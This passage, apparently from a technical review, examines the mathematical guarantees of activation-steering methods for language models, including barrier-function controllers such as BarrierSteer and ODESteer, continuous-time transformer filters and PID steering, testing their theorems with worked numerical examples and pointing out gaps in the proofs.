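For more than two barriers, Tran and colleagues merge them into a single one. An activation is acceptable when its lowest score is at least zero, but the minimum of several functions has kinks where no gradient exists. They use a smooth substitute, the log-sum-exp formula:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(Σ_k e^(−κb_k(h)))

B is never above the lowest score, and with K barriers it is at most (ln K)/κ below that score. For two scores of 0.5 and 2, B is 0.30 at κ = 1 and 0.50 at κ = 10. If B is at least zero, every individual score is too, so the merged region is a conservative version of the region that satisfies every barrier. Researchers can also train barriers on separate harms and merge them later without retraining.

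The parameter κ determines how conservative the merged region is. In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues used four barriers and κ = 100, which puts B at most 0.014 below the lowest score. When they merged 14 barriers for 14 categories of harm, they used κ = 0.01, and the gap can then reach (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264. An activation that all 14 barriers score at 100 has B = −164, which is outside the region. To be inside, an activation needs an average score of at least 264. The hinge loss doesn't reward safe activations for scoring above zero, so the merged region could easily be empty. The individual scores still determine whether the controller acts, so it doesn't correct every token. When it does act, the low value of B makes the required correction large, and the gradient of B is close to an average of all 14 gradients. This κ may suit the experiment, but a proof that the activation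 approaches the region B ≥ 0 is of little use if that region is empty.

### Testing Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of BarrierSteer states that the solution u satisfies

∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0

and that the merged region is therefore locally forward invariant. According to the proof, an activation h becomes an activation h′ with B(h′) ≥ B(h)·e^(−α). An activation inside the region stays inside, and for one outside, the violation shrinks by at least the factor e^(−α). The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the difference between successive activations approximates the motion well over one step.

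The inequality for u holds because u solves the quadratic program. The step from that inequality to the position of h′ is less certain, as a one-component example with b(h) = h shows. The allowed region is h ≥ 0 and the current activation is h_t = −1, so the condition reduces to u ≥ α.

| Previous activation | α | Motion before correction | Motion after correction | Corrected activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
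| 0.5 | 0.01 | −1.5 | 0.01 | 0.51, inside |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.49, outside |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5, inside |
| −5 | 0.01 | 4 | 4 | −1, outside |

With α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the controller does little more than cancel the latest drop in the score. This keeps an activation inside the safe set if the previous one was inside, but a single correction barely helps once the activations are outside. Under the exponential bound alone, a violation would take 69 tokens to halve. A larger α brings the activation back faster but changes it more, so Tran and colleagues use α to balance safety against performance on ordinary tasks.

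The last row contradicts the theorem's conclusion. The violation at h_t is 1, so after the update it should be at most e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. The violation stays at 1 because the latest motion was already toward the region and fast enough to satisfy the condition, so the controller leaves the activation where it is. The contradiction arises because the proof adds u to h_t, which would take the activation from −1 to 3, while the actual update adds u to h_(t−1), which takes it from −5 to −1.

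A different guarantee does hold for the update when the barrier is linear. The condition then implies

b(corrected h_t) ≥ b(h_(t−1)) − αb(h_t)

If the previous activation was inside and the current one is outside, neither term on the right is negative, so the corrected activation is inside. This covers the first row of the table for any positive α.

#### Curved boundaries and finite steps

BarrierSteer's barriers are nonlinear, and with a curved boundary even this weaker guarantee can fail. Suppose activations have two components and the unsafe ones fill a disc of radius 1, so b(h) = |h|² − 1. The previous activation is (−1, 0.6), which is safe, and the current one is (0, 0.5), which is unsafe. The gradient at (0, 0.5) is (0, 1), so the condition restricts only the vertical part of the motion. With α = 0.01, the controller changes that part from −0.1 to 0.0075 and leaves the horizontal part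 unchanged. The corrected activation is about (0, 0.61), still well inside the disc. In continuous time, the controller would have recomputed the gradient at every point along the path and steered the activation around the disc.

Engineers meet the same problem when a digital controller measures a machine at intervals and holds its input constant in between. The standard guarantee depends on computing and applying the input continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. Meeting the condition only at the moments of measurement is not sufficient for safety, according to *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), which adds a margin for the error that can build up between them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves instead that a somewhat larger region stays invariant if the error from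 holding the input is small enough. A third solution, in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), drops the rate of change and compares b before and after a whole step:

b(after) − b(before) ≥ −γ(b(before)) + δ

Here γ has the same role as α, and δ is a buffer for what happens during the step. If δ is large enough, a controller that meets this condition keeps the system safe at all times.

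BarrierSteer has no such margin or buffer. For a single correction, one could instead evaluate the barriers again at the corrected activation and repeat the update if necessary, which would take little compute. The published algorithm makes at most one update per token, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that one update may leave the activation outside the region.

#### What the assumed motion omits

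BarrierSteer also acts later than a standard barrier controller. Suppose b(h) = h again and the activation moves from 1 to 0.2. With α = 0.01, the barrier condition allows a fall of only 0.002, so the quadratic program would hold the activation at 0.998. BarrierSteer does nothing, because 0.2 is still inside the safe set. This is probably sensible, since the strict condition would interfere with almost every harmless token that lowers the score. But it means that BarrierSteer repairs violations after they occur instead of preventing them.

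The assumption ḣ = u is accurate for the edit itself, because the controller can write any vector into layer 20, but it does not describe what happens at the next token. Under this assumption, the activation would stay where it is without input, whereas a language model computes a new activation after every token it draws. The new activation may be far from the region even if the last correction worked perfectly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the region stays invariant despite disturbances to the dynamics. Using such a result here would require a bound on how far one token can move the activation, which Tran and colleagues do not give.

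For one activation and one linear boundary, LiSeCo has the stronger theorem because its correction always ends at an acceptable score. BarrierSteer allows a more flexible region, and its fast update usually points in a useful direction. Its low attack success rates are experimental results and do not follow from Theorem 1. Tran and colleagues disclaim any worst-case guarantee for the text because the barriers are learned from finite data and later layers can still turn an acceptable activation into unsafe output.

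### ODESteer: steering as movement along a path

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, start from ordinary activation steering. They write Activation Addition as x + Tv, with T for the strength, allow v to depend on the activation, and read the formula as an approximate solution of a differential equation:

ẋ = v(x)

Euler's method is the simplest numerical way to solve such an equation. It follows the current direction for a short time, recomputes the direction and repeats. Activation Addition is Euler's method with a single step of size T.

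Time in this equation measures how far the steering has gone, not layers or tokens, and it runs from 0 to T while the activation stays at one layer. The model's own computation does not change the activation during that interval, so Zhao and colleagues can choose the dynamics freely. The equation defines the method in ODESteer, whereas BarrierSteer uses ẋ = u to approximate the model's behaviour.

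#### The barrier as a density ratio

To choose v, they compare two distributions of activations. Let p₊(x) be the probability density of desired activations at x and p₋(x) that of undesired ones. Their barrier is

b(x) = ln(p₊(x)/p₋(x))

The function b is positive where desired activations are denser than undesired ones and negative where undesired ones are denser. The steering direction is the gradient of b, the direction in which b increases fastest.

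Two familiar steering vectors are special cases. If both distributions are Gaussian with means μ₊ and μ₋ and unit variance in every direction, the gradient is the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. If a linear probe estimates the ratio by logistic regression, the gradient is the probe's weight vector. Zhao and colleagues also include methods that optimise a score of the output, by setting b to the score minus a threshold. Their framework does not include steering directions from sparse autoencoders.

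In both special cases the gradient is the same everywhere, so ten steps of size T/10 end exactly where one step of size T would. Smaller steps matter only if the direction changes along the way. ODESteer therefore uses a curved barrier. It scales each activation to length one, computes 8,000 random features that approximate a polynomial of degree two, and fits a logistic regression to them. The resulting equation is

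ẋ = ∇b(x)/|∇b(x)|

The activation moves at speed one, so T is the length of the path. The implementation takes ten Euler steps at one layer for every new token. T is between 3 and 4 for Mistral-7B and between 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B.

Smaller steps can keep an activation from overshooting the allowed region. Suppose desired activations cluster tightly around zero while undesired ones are spread out, which makes the log ratio a downward parabola such as b(x) = 1 − x². The allowed region then runs from −1 to 1. If an activation starts at 3.2 and T is 5, one step takes it past the region to −1.8. With ten steps of 0.5, it reaches 0.2 after six steps, then alternates between −0.3 and 0.2, ending inside the region at 0.2. In the experiments, ten steps did better than one, but most of the gain over a linear probe came from the curved barrier and was already present with one step.

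#### What ODESteer proves

The main result, Proposition 2, is that b rises along the path almost everywhere. The proof takes one line. Along the path, the rate of change of b is

∇b(x)·∇b(x)/|∇b(x)| = |∇b(x)|

which is positive unless the gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues also followed 100 undesired activations from a truthfulness benchmark, and b increased along their paths.

Forward invariance follows for the exact solution. If b starts at zero or above and never falls, the activation stays in the region however long the steering continues. With Euler's method, b can fall slightly, as in the parabola example, where it drops from 0.96 to 0.91 when the activation moves from 0.2 to −0.3.

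The claim about activations that start outside the region is weaker. In their Proposition 1, Zhao and colleagues quote a simplified version of the theorem of Ames and colleagues, under which any path eventually enters the region and stays there if b rises at every point. But b can rise forever without reaching zero. For example, b(x) = −e^(−x) stays negative as x grows. The original condition, ḃ ≥ −αb, requires b to rise outside the region at a rate of at least α times the violation. Unlike a merely positive rate, this prevents b from stalling while a violation remains.

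A gradient that is nonzero almost everywhere also doesn't guarantee that an activation reaches the region. Suppose b has two peaks, of heights −0.5 and 1, and its gradient is zero at only a few isolated points. An activation that starts near the lower peak climbs to the top and stops there, outside the region. The proof of Proposition 2 does not exclude such a barrier.

Even when a path leads into the region, the steering may stop before reaching it. If b(x) = x and an activation starts at −10, a path of length 4 ends at −6. ODESteer sets the length in advance and never checks whether b has reached zero, so an activation already well inside the region moves as far as one outside. With a linear barrier, the method reduces to the fixed-length step that Cheng and Amo Alonso derived for a capped correction.

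The differential equation motivates a better design, one that recomputes the direction as the activation moves. It also gives researchers a common way to compare steering vectors, by the barriers they imply. However, its form of invariance applies only to the pseudo-time of the steering. Zhao and colleagues steer Mistral-7B at layer 16, where further steering would not push an activation back out of the region, but layer 17 still could.

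## Proofs for an idealised continuous-time transformer

BarrierSteer and ODESteer use rules of motion that their designers chose, whereas *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) starts from the transformer's own equations. It replaces the stack of layers with a continuum, so depth becomes time and the activations obey a differential equation. It then studies whether a controller acting on a single token can keep a toxicity score below a limit. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and adds a safety margin.

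### From layers to a differential equation

A layer adds its output to the activation it receives, just as each step of Euler's method adds a small change to the current value. If each layer changes the activation only slightly, the stack of layers resembles Euler's method for some equation ẋ = f(t, x), where t is depth. For example, the solution of ẋ = x that starts at 1 grows to 2.718 in one unit of time. Ten layers that each add a tenth of the current value reach 2.594, and a hundred layers that each add a hundredth reach 2.705.

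Mathematicians have used this idea to model tokens as particles that attract one another while moving through the layers. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves, for example, that the tokens eventually gather in clusters.

A layered network's weights determine how closely it follows such an equation. Under some smoothness conditions, a deep enough network stays arbitrarily close to the continuous solution if its weights follow a known, bounded path through depth. Training sets each layer's weights from data, so it provides no such path. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe results in which penalising weights that change too quickly from layer to layer restores convergence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves convergence to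 a single flow if the weights approach a limiting path as the network gets deeper. Without a limiting path, each network only stays near its own equation.

The updates must also shrink in proportion to 1/L in a network of L layers. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) reports that with random initial weights and updates proportional to 1/√L, the limit contains random noise. A deployed model has one set of weights and a fixed number of layers, so none of these limits shows how far it is from a continuous path.

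### Tokens on an ellipsoid

Let y_1, …, y_k be the activations of the k tokens in a pass. In the model of Silvestre and colleagues, normalisation rescales every activation so that it satisfies yᵀWy = 1 for a fixed positive-definite matrix W. The points that satisfy this equation form an ellipsoid, or a sphere if W is the identity matrix I. Activations can only move along its surface, so the model projects each velocity onto the directions tangent to the surface. With Π_i for the projection at y_i and a single attention head, tokens 2 to k obey

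ẏ_i = Π_i [ Σ_j a_ij U y_j + W₂ σ(W₁ y_i + b₁) + b₂ ]

The sum is the attention part. The weight a_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and it increases with the match y_iᵀP y_j, where P combines the query and key weights. The matrix U transforms what token i receives. The other terms are the feedforward part (the MLP), which Silvestre and colleagues added to an earlier continuous model. All the weights may vary with depth. The attention and feedforward parts together form the drift.

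The ellipsoid describes some transformers better than others. In the layer equations at the start of the report, Norm rescales only the copy of the activation that attention and the MLP read, so the residual stream can change length. Even for models that normalise the residual sum, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues derive the sphere only when the learned scale is equal in all components, and they conjecture a surface of the same general shape for other scales.

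### A controller on the first token

The controller puts one extra token in front of the prompt and moves it while the pass goes on:

ẏ_1 = Π_1 u

Silvestre and colleagues compare this to prefixing, in which a developer adds fixed tokens to the prompt to steer the model away from toxic answers. Here the prefix moves during the pass and no longer follows the transformer's own dynamics.

The toxicity score comes from the last token, because the model uses y_k to predict the next one. A classifier scores the sentence that would result from appending the predicted token. With the prompt fixed, this score is a function s(y_k). If γ is the highest acceptable score, the *clearance* is

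h = γ − s(y_k)

and a state is acceptable when h ≥ 0. The filter of Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, acts later, on the token that the model predicts.

The proof requires s to have continuous second derivatives. A classifier that scored only the most probable next token would not qualify, because its score would stay constant until another token became the most probable and then jump. The expected score over all possible next tokens would vary smoothly, but limiting it to 0.05 would still allow a one-in-twenty chance of drawing a token that makes the sentence fully toxic.

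As with other controllers that act across layers, the guarantee covers one forward pass at a time. Each new pass has its own function s, and the starting conditions must hold again.

### Relative degree two

The ordinary barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, limits how fast the clearance may fall. The controller can't enforce it directly because u sets only the first token's velocity, while ḣ depends on the last token's velocity, which depends on the first token's position through attention. So u changes ḣ only as the first token moves. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the *relative degree* of a barrier function as the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears, so h has relative degree two.

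The usual solution is to define a second function,

h₁ = ḣ + αh

and apply the barrier condition to that:

ḣ₁ ≥ −α₁h₁

If h₁ starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there. Then ḣ ≥ −αh holds throughout, which also keeps h at zero or above. When the rates α and α₁ are constant, *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) calls h an exponential control barrier function.

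A car approaching a wall has relative degree two if the driver controls the brake rather than the speed. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, with α = 0.5 and α₁ = 1 per second. When the car is 10 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second, h₁ = −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, and the condition requires the car to decelerate by at least 1 metre per second squared. At 6 metres per second, h₁ is −1, so the guarantee does not apply even though the wall is 10 metres away. Similarly, a prompt with a low toxicity score falls outside the guarantee if its score rises too fast at the start of the pass.

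### What the first token can influence

The second-order condition is useful only if u can change ḣ₁. Its effect depends on how the last token's velocity responds to a small movement of the first token. For one head, the derivative is the matrix

M = a_k1 U [ I + (y_1 − Σ_j a_kj y_j) y_kᵀP ]

Moving the first token changes both the content the last token receives and how the last token divides its attention. Silvestre and colleagues require this response to be *surjective*, meaning that suitable movements of the first token can change the last token's velocity in every tangent direction. They also require the gradient of s to be nonzero outside the interior of the safe set.

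The paper proves that, at any given state, surjectivity holds for almost every choice of attention weights. The determinant of M is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights drawn from a continuous distribution would almost surely miss. A single choice of weights with a nonzero determinant rules out the first possibility. Setting P = 0 and U = I makes attention uniform and gives M = I/k, where k is the number of tokens, so the determinant is nonzero. The input's influence can be weak, however. In this example, with 1,000 tokens, the input has to be about 1,000 times as large as the acceleration it produces.

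A result about almost all weights does not settle whether a given model qualifies, because its trained weights may be among the exceptions. Singh and colleagues also point out that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. For example, if p is a weight and x is a state between 0 and 1, only one weight makes p − x zero at any given state, but every weight between 0 and 1 makes it zero at some state. They therefore require checking the deployed weights over the whole region of states that the guarantee is meant to cover.

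#### Where the controller loses its influence

Singh and colleagues propose to check that the determinant of M is nonzero. This is not sufficient, because the tokens can move only along the surface. Place two tokens on a circle at angles θ₁ and θ₂, with P = 0, U = I and no feedforward part. The determinant of M is 1/4 everywhere, and the last token turns at the rate

θ̇₂ = ½ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

This rate is at its maximum when the tokens are a quarter turn apart, so a small turn of the first token has no first-order effect on it, and the controller loses its influence on ḣ₁.

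Such positions exist whatever the weights are. If the other tokens are held fixed while the first ranges over the ellipsoid, ḣ reaches a maximum at some position, because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded. Small movements of the first token from that position have no first-order effect on ḣ. Theorem 3.1 of Silvestre and colleagues assumes surjectivity throughout a region that contains the safe set. If the safe set contains a state with given positions of the other tokens, it also contains the state with the first token at the maximising position, since h is the same there and h₁ is at least as high. The theorem's assumptions therefore contradict each other unless the safe set is empty or contains every state.

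In the circle example, the first token can turn the last one at a rate of at most ½. If the rest of the network turned it toward toxicity at a rate of 1, no input, however large, could prevent that. The theorem of Singh and colleagues avoids the contradiction because it applies only while the state stays in a region D where the controller has influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the state will stay there.

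### A margin from the limit

A barrier that keeps h at zero or above still lets it stay very close to zero, where a small error is enough to cross the limit. Singh and colleagues add a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without bound as the clearance falls toward a chosen margin ε. Their main example is

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε))

They also choose a target clearance h_c, larger than ε, and require

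V̇ ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c))

where β is a positive rate. Below the target, the penalty must shrink toward V(h_c). It can't shrink toward zero indefinitely, because h never exceeds γ. Dividing by the slope of V turns the condition into a minimum rate for the clearance:

ḣ ≥ w(h) = β(V(h) − V(h_c))/|V′(h)|

With the settings from their simulation, ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Clearance h | Penalty V(h) | Minimum rate w(h) |
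|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 4.62 | 0.009 |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.115 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.73 |

Clearance needs to increase only slowly near the margin ε, because the penalty is so steep there that a tiny gain in clearance reduces V a great deal. The required rate is highest between the margin and the target. Above the target, the clearance may fall.

As before, the controller has to work through the second derivative. Singh and colleagues require h₁ ≥ w(h) + αh and enforce this with a quadratic program whose solution is a formula. Their Theorem 1 then guarantees a floor for as long as the state remains in D:

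h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_c}

The proof relies on V never exceeding the larger of V(h(0)) and V(h_c). Since V decreases as h increases, this upper bound on V gives a lower bound on h. A pass that starts with a clearance of 0.2 never drops below 0.2 and recovers toward 0.3. One that starts at 0.45 may drop to 0.3 but no further, so its toxicity score stays at or below 0.2.

The theorem also requires ḣ(0) ≥ w(h(0)). At a clearance of 0.2, the toxicity score must already be falling at a rate of at least 0.115 when the pass begins. This excludes many of the prompts where a filter would be most useful, and Singh and colleagues propose no way to handle them.

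#### Errors in the input

Suppose the applied input differs from the intended one by at most δ. Let L be the largest effect an input of size one can have on ḣ₁. If the designer knows δ and L, adding Lδ to the constraint preserves the original floor. Without this adjustment, a lower floor still holds for errors up to a *disturbance budget* δ*. With the simulation's settings, δ* is the highest value of w(h) divided by L, or about 0.117/L. Errors of half that size lower the guaranteed floor from 0.3 to about 0.27, and errors equal to the budget lower it to about 0.19, provided the pass starts above the new floor.

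The budget covers only errors that enter through the first token. An error in the drift, such as the difference between the continuous equation and a real stack of layers, changes ḣ directly, and u can't cancel it immediately. Singh and colleagues sketch an argument for this case but say explicitly that they don't claim a theorem.

#### Errors in the classifier

Many toxicity classifiers lack the second derivatives that the proof needs. Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth substitute s̃ that differs from the real score s by at most η everywhere on the ellipsoid. If the filter keeps a margin ε̃ for the substitute, then

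h = γ − s ≥ γ − s̃ − η ≥ ε̃ − η

With ε̃ = 0.1 and η = 0.03, the real classifier retains a margin of 0.07. If η exceeds ε̃, the bound no longer guarantees that the real score stays below the limit.

Establishing η is difficult. Tests on sample texts can't bound an error over a whole surface, and if the real classifier's score jumps from 0 to 1, any continuous substitute is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere near the jump.

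### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues tested both filters on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens that move on a circle. The score was 1 − y_2·y*, where y* is a fixed safe direction, so it was zero when the last token pointed in that direction. They ran 150 trials without disturbances and 40 trials at each level of adversarial disturbance.

| Result | Second-order barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
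|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest clearance | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean of the lowest clearance | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Crossed the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the limit, δ = 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the limit, δ = 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Root-mean-square input | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept the last token further from the limit, but its input was 56 times as large. On a circle, an input of 24.2 moves the first token around almost four times per unit of time. If a pass of 48 layers lasted one unit, the token would move about 29 degrees per layer, which is hard to reconcile with the small changes the continuous model assumes.

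In two of the 150 undisturbed trials (1.3 per cent), the clearance fell below ε, although the theorem rules this out for the continuous system. Singh and colleagues think the likely cause is that the simulation holds the input constant between time steps, but they have not yet repeated the simulation with shorter steps. The positions where the first token loses its influence may also contribute, since the correction grows without bound near them. With a disturbance of 0.1, the clearance fell below ε in 42 per cent of trials. Singh and colleagues say the experiment does not yet confirm the disturbance budget.

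### What carries over to a real transformer

Singh and colleagues limit their guarantees to the continuous model and its score, and make no claim about deployed language models. They note that the model leaves out discrete layers, finite numerical precision, causal masking and random token sampling.

Causal masking, which stops a token from attending to later ones, is probably the least serious of these. Silvestre and colleagues state that their results hold with or without it. This is correct for the formula M, because the last token has no later tokens to ignore. Discrete layers and sampling are harder to dismiss, since the proof is about controlling a continuous path and the user reads tokens sampled at the end of it. Silvestre and colleagues also left controller design out of their paper and reported no experiments.

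The continuous model has nevertheless predicted a behaviour seen in real networks, in which attention gradually pulls all tokens toward the same point, a state that control theorists call consensus. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B on 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each, repeatedly feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. They report that the tokens aligned with one another whether the weights were trained or random, and also when the feedforward layers, which the theory omits, were present. After an ordinary sentence had gone through GPT-2 XL four times, almost every position decoded to "The".

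Altafini (2026) studies the layered version directly in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*. He finds the same types of equilibrium as in continuous time, with matching stability. In a simpler case with uniform attention, his proof needs an upper limit on the step size. He also ran the attention dynamics with the learned weights of ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, and the tokens converged to the predicted point. The test used a simplified normalisation and no feedforward part.

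These results support intervening on the first token. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that, in one case of causal attention with U = I for every head, the first token stays fixed and the others converge to it from almost any starting arrangement. But consensus is a long-run property, and it appeared in the tests only after repeated passes. A barrier has to hold at every depth within a single pass, so a model that correctly predicts where the tokens end up can still be too inaccurate at earlier depths for the barrier.

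The margin may be the most useful part of this work for engineering, because a designer can compare it with the continuous model's error. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) bounds the distance between a layered transformer and its continuous counterpart. Suppose a similar bound for the controlled system put that distance at 0.02 or less, and the score changed by at most 2 per unit of distance. The two models' scores could then differ by at most 0.04, so a margin of 0.1 would leave 0.06. Neither Silvestre and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues calculate such a bound for a trained model. The bound may be too loose to help, because worst-case bounds of this type usually grow exponentially with depth and with the sensitivity of the layers.

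## Proofs about error that feedback removes: PID steering

A barrier function keeps a state within a region, but not at any particular point in it. Another classical guarantee is that the gap between the state and a setpoint shrinks and stays small despite disturbances, usually through a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Nguyen and colleagues apply this controller across the layers of a language model, using the gap between the average activations on two sets of texts as the error. Their theorems are about these average activations, and some of the proofs contain mistakes. Two later controllers measure the error during the run, one at every new token and the other from the movements of a robot arm.

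### Proportional, integral and derivative action

Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and a house loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than outside. A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, say 0.4 kilowatts for each degree below the setpoint of 20 °C. The house settles at 16 °C, where the boiler supplies the 1.6 kilowatts that the house loses. It can't stay at 20 °C, because the error there is zero and the boiler is off. The remaining 4 degrees are the *steady-state error*. Raising the *gain*, the heat supplied per degree of error, from 0.4 to 1.9 kilowatts cuts the steady-state error to 1 degree, but no finite gain removes it.

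Integral action adds up past errors and supplies extra heat in proportion to the sum. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it is large enough to supply the 2 kilowatts the house needs at 20 °C. But the sum may grow too large on the way. The temperature then *overshoots* the setpoint, and the sum shrinks only while the house is too warm. Derivative action responds to the error's rate of change and reduces the heat when the house is warming quickly.

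With layers in place of time, the input at layer k is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the error at layer k and the three K's are the gains.

### An error with one component

Suppose the error follows

e(k+1) = (0.9 − K)e(k) + 0.1

Each layer passes on 90 per cent of the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.1, while a proportional controller subtracts K times the received error. The error settles at 0.1/(0.1 + K), which is 1 without control, 0.20 for K = 0.4 and 0.11 for K = 0.8. If K exceeds 0.9, the error alternates above and below its final value. Proportional control can't bring the final error down to 0.05, because that would require K = 1.9, at which the error no longer converges.

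An integral term also subtracts 0.1·s(k), where s(k) is the sum of all earlier errors. The error can settle only if s stops changing, which requires an error of zero. At that point s is 1, so the integral term cancels the 0.1 that each layer adds.

| Layer | K = 0.4 | K = 0.8 | K = 0.4 with integral term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
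| 7 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

The integral term eventually leaves a smaller error than K = 0.8 does, but from layer 5 to layer 9 its error is larger in magnitude.

### Three steering methods as proportional controllers

For Nguyen and colleagues, the error r(k) is the ordinary steering vector, the target mean minus the source mean. A proportional controller then supplies u(k) = K_p r(k), and the three methods differ in how they measure the error and apply the input:

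| Method | When the researcher measures r(k) | Steered activation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | All layers at once, on the unaltered model | x + αu |
| Directional Ablation | All layers at once, on the unaltered model | x − u(u·x) |
| Mean-AcT | Layer by layer, with earlier corrections in place | x + αu |

The interpretation fits Mean-AcT best. When the vectors are measured on the unaltered model, an integral term only adds up earlier steering vectors. If the unaltered model has an error of 1 at each of ten layers, the sum reaches 10 even if the first correction already removed the error. The original form of Activation Addition also acts at only one layer, so it has no series of corrections over which an error could converge.

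Directional Ablation fits less well because u appears twice in its formula, so doubling K_p quadruples what the method subtracts. The theorems below don't apply to this method, because they assume that the controller adds u to the activation.

### What the theorems claim

The proofs start from an approximate equation for the average error:

ē(k+1) = Āē(k) − Āu(k) + w(k)

The matrix Ā describes how the layer responds, on average over the target texts, to a small change in its input, and it may differ from layer to layer. The disturbance w arises mainly because texts differ. Suppose two texts have errors of 2 and 0, and the layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.5. The average error is 1 and the average multiplier is 0.75, so the predicted new average error is 0.75. The actual new average is 1, so w is 0.25.

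Nguyen and colleagues aim for *input-to-state stability*. A system has this property if the effect of the starting error dies out and what remains is bounded in terms of the largest disturbance. For proportional control, they assume that Ā never stretches a vector by more than a factor M and that K_p lies within 1/M of 1. Then

|ē(k)| ≤ q^k |ē(0)| + W/(1 − q), with q = M|1 − K_p|

where W is the size of the largest disturbance. If Ā and w settle to constant values, so does the error:

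ē = (I − Ā(1 − K_p))⁻¹ w

This is zero only if w is zero. The example above has Ā = 0.9, w = 0.1 and K = 0.9K_p.

The formula gives the error just before each correction. At K_p = 1, the correction moves the source mean exactly onto the target mean, and the next layer then opens a new gap of size w. To prevent that gap, an integral term must push the mean past the target, by 0.11 in the example, so that the next layer brings it back to the target.

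The guarantees may hold only for a narrow range of gains. For Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues report limits on the integral gain that imply an M of about 4.3. With that M, their theorem on proportional steering covers K_p from about 0.77 to 1.23. Steering at half strength may still work well, but it falls outside this range.

Three further results concern the other terms:

- Proposition 3 claims that a controller with an integral term is input-to-state stable if q + M|K_i| < 1. The integral term then cancels the *matched* part of the disturbance, meaning the part that some input could produce through Ā. If Ā and w settle, only the unmatched part leaves an error.
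- According to Theorem 1, adding a small enough derivative term to a stable controller of this kind keeps it stable.
- Theorem 2 claims that the derivative term never increases the size of the first overshoot.

### Where the proofs fail

The proof of Proposition 3 replaces every term by its size. This discards the minus sign that makes the integral term oppose the error. The growth rates λ of the resulting bound satisfy

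λ² − (q + 1)λ + q − M|K_i| = 0

but the appendix has a plus sign before M|K_i|. With the correct sign, one root is always greater than 1, so the bound grows from layer to layer and proves nothing.

The proposition itself is also false as stated. For Gemma-2-9B with K_p = 1, it implies that every integral gain between −0.23 and 0.23 is stable. But if a layer has Ā = 0.9 and the gain is −0.2, the integral term reinforces the error, which grows by about 16 per cent per layer. If Ā is negative, positive gains make the error grow in the same way.

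The claim holds for a single component with a fixed positive Ā and a positive gain, as in the example. A general theorem would need an assumption about the direction in which each layer responds. Nguyen and colleagues report that the response along the direction of the initial error is never negative, but an activation has thousands of other directions. Theorem 1 still holds if one assumes a stable integral controller instead of deriving it from Proposition 3.

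Theorem 2 also fails in the example. With K = 0.4 and an integral gain of 0.1, adding a derivative gain of 0.05 raises the first overshoot from 0.160 to 0.163. The proof assumes that both controllers have accumulated the same past error, but the derivative term makes the error fall more slowly, so a larger sum builds up. Derivative action still tends to reduce overshoot, but the effect depends on the gains. When the integral gain is raised to 0.3, for example, a derivative gain of 0.2 cuts the first overshoot from 0.60 to 0.55.

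The equation for the average error also leaves out the curvature of the layers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that curvature only adds to w, which stays bounded because the controller keeps the error bounded. But the controller keeps the error bounded only if w is bounded, so the argument is circular. For example, if e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + e(k)², an error of 0.4 shrinks, but an error of 1 grows to 1.5, then 3, then 10.5. At best, the theorems hold when the initial error is small enough.

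### A plateau in a model with few layers

To test the prediction of a steady-state error, Nguyen and colleagues ran the controllers on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They plotted the inner product of the initial average error with the average error at each layer. A value that stays above zero means that part of the initial error persists.

The results reportedly matched the theory. Under proportional control, the curve fell and then levelled off above zero. With an integral term, it crossed zero, dipped far below it, and then stayed close to zero. Adding a derivative term made the dip much smaller.

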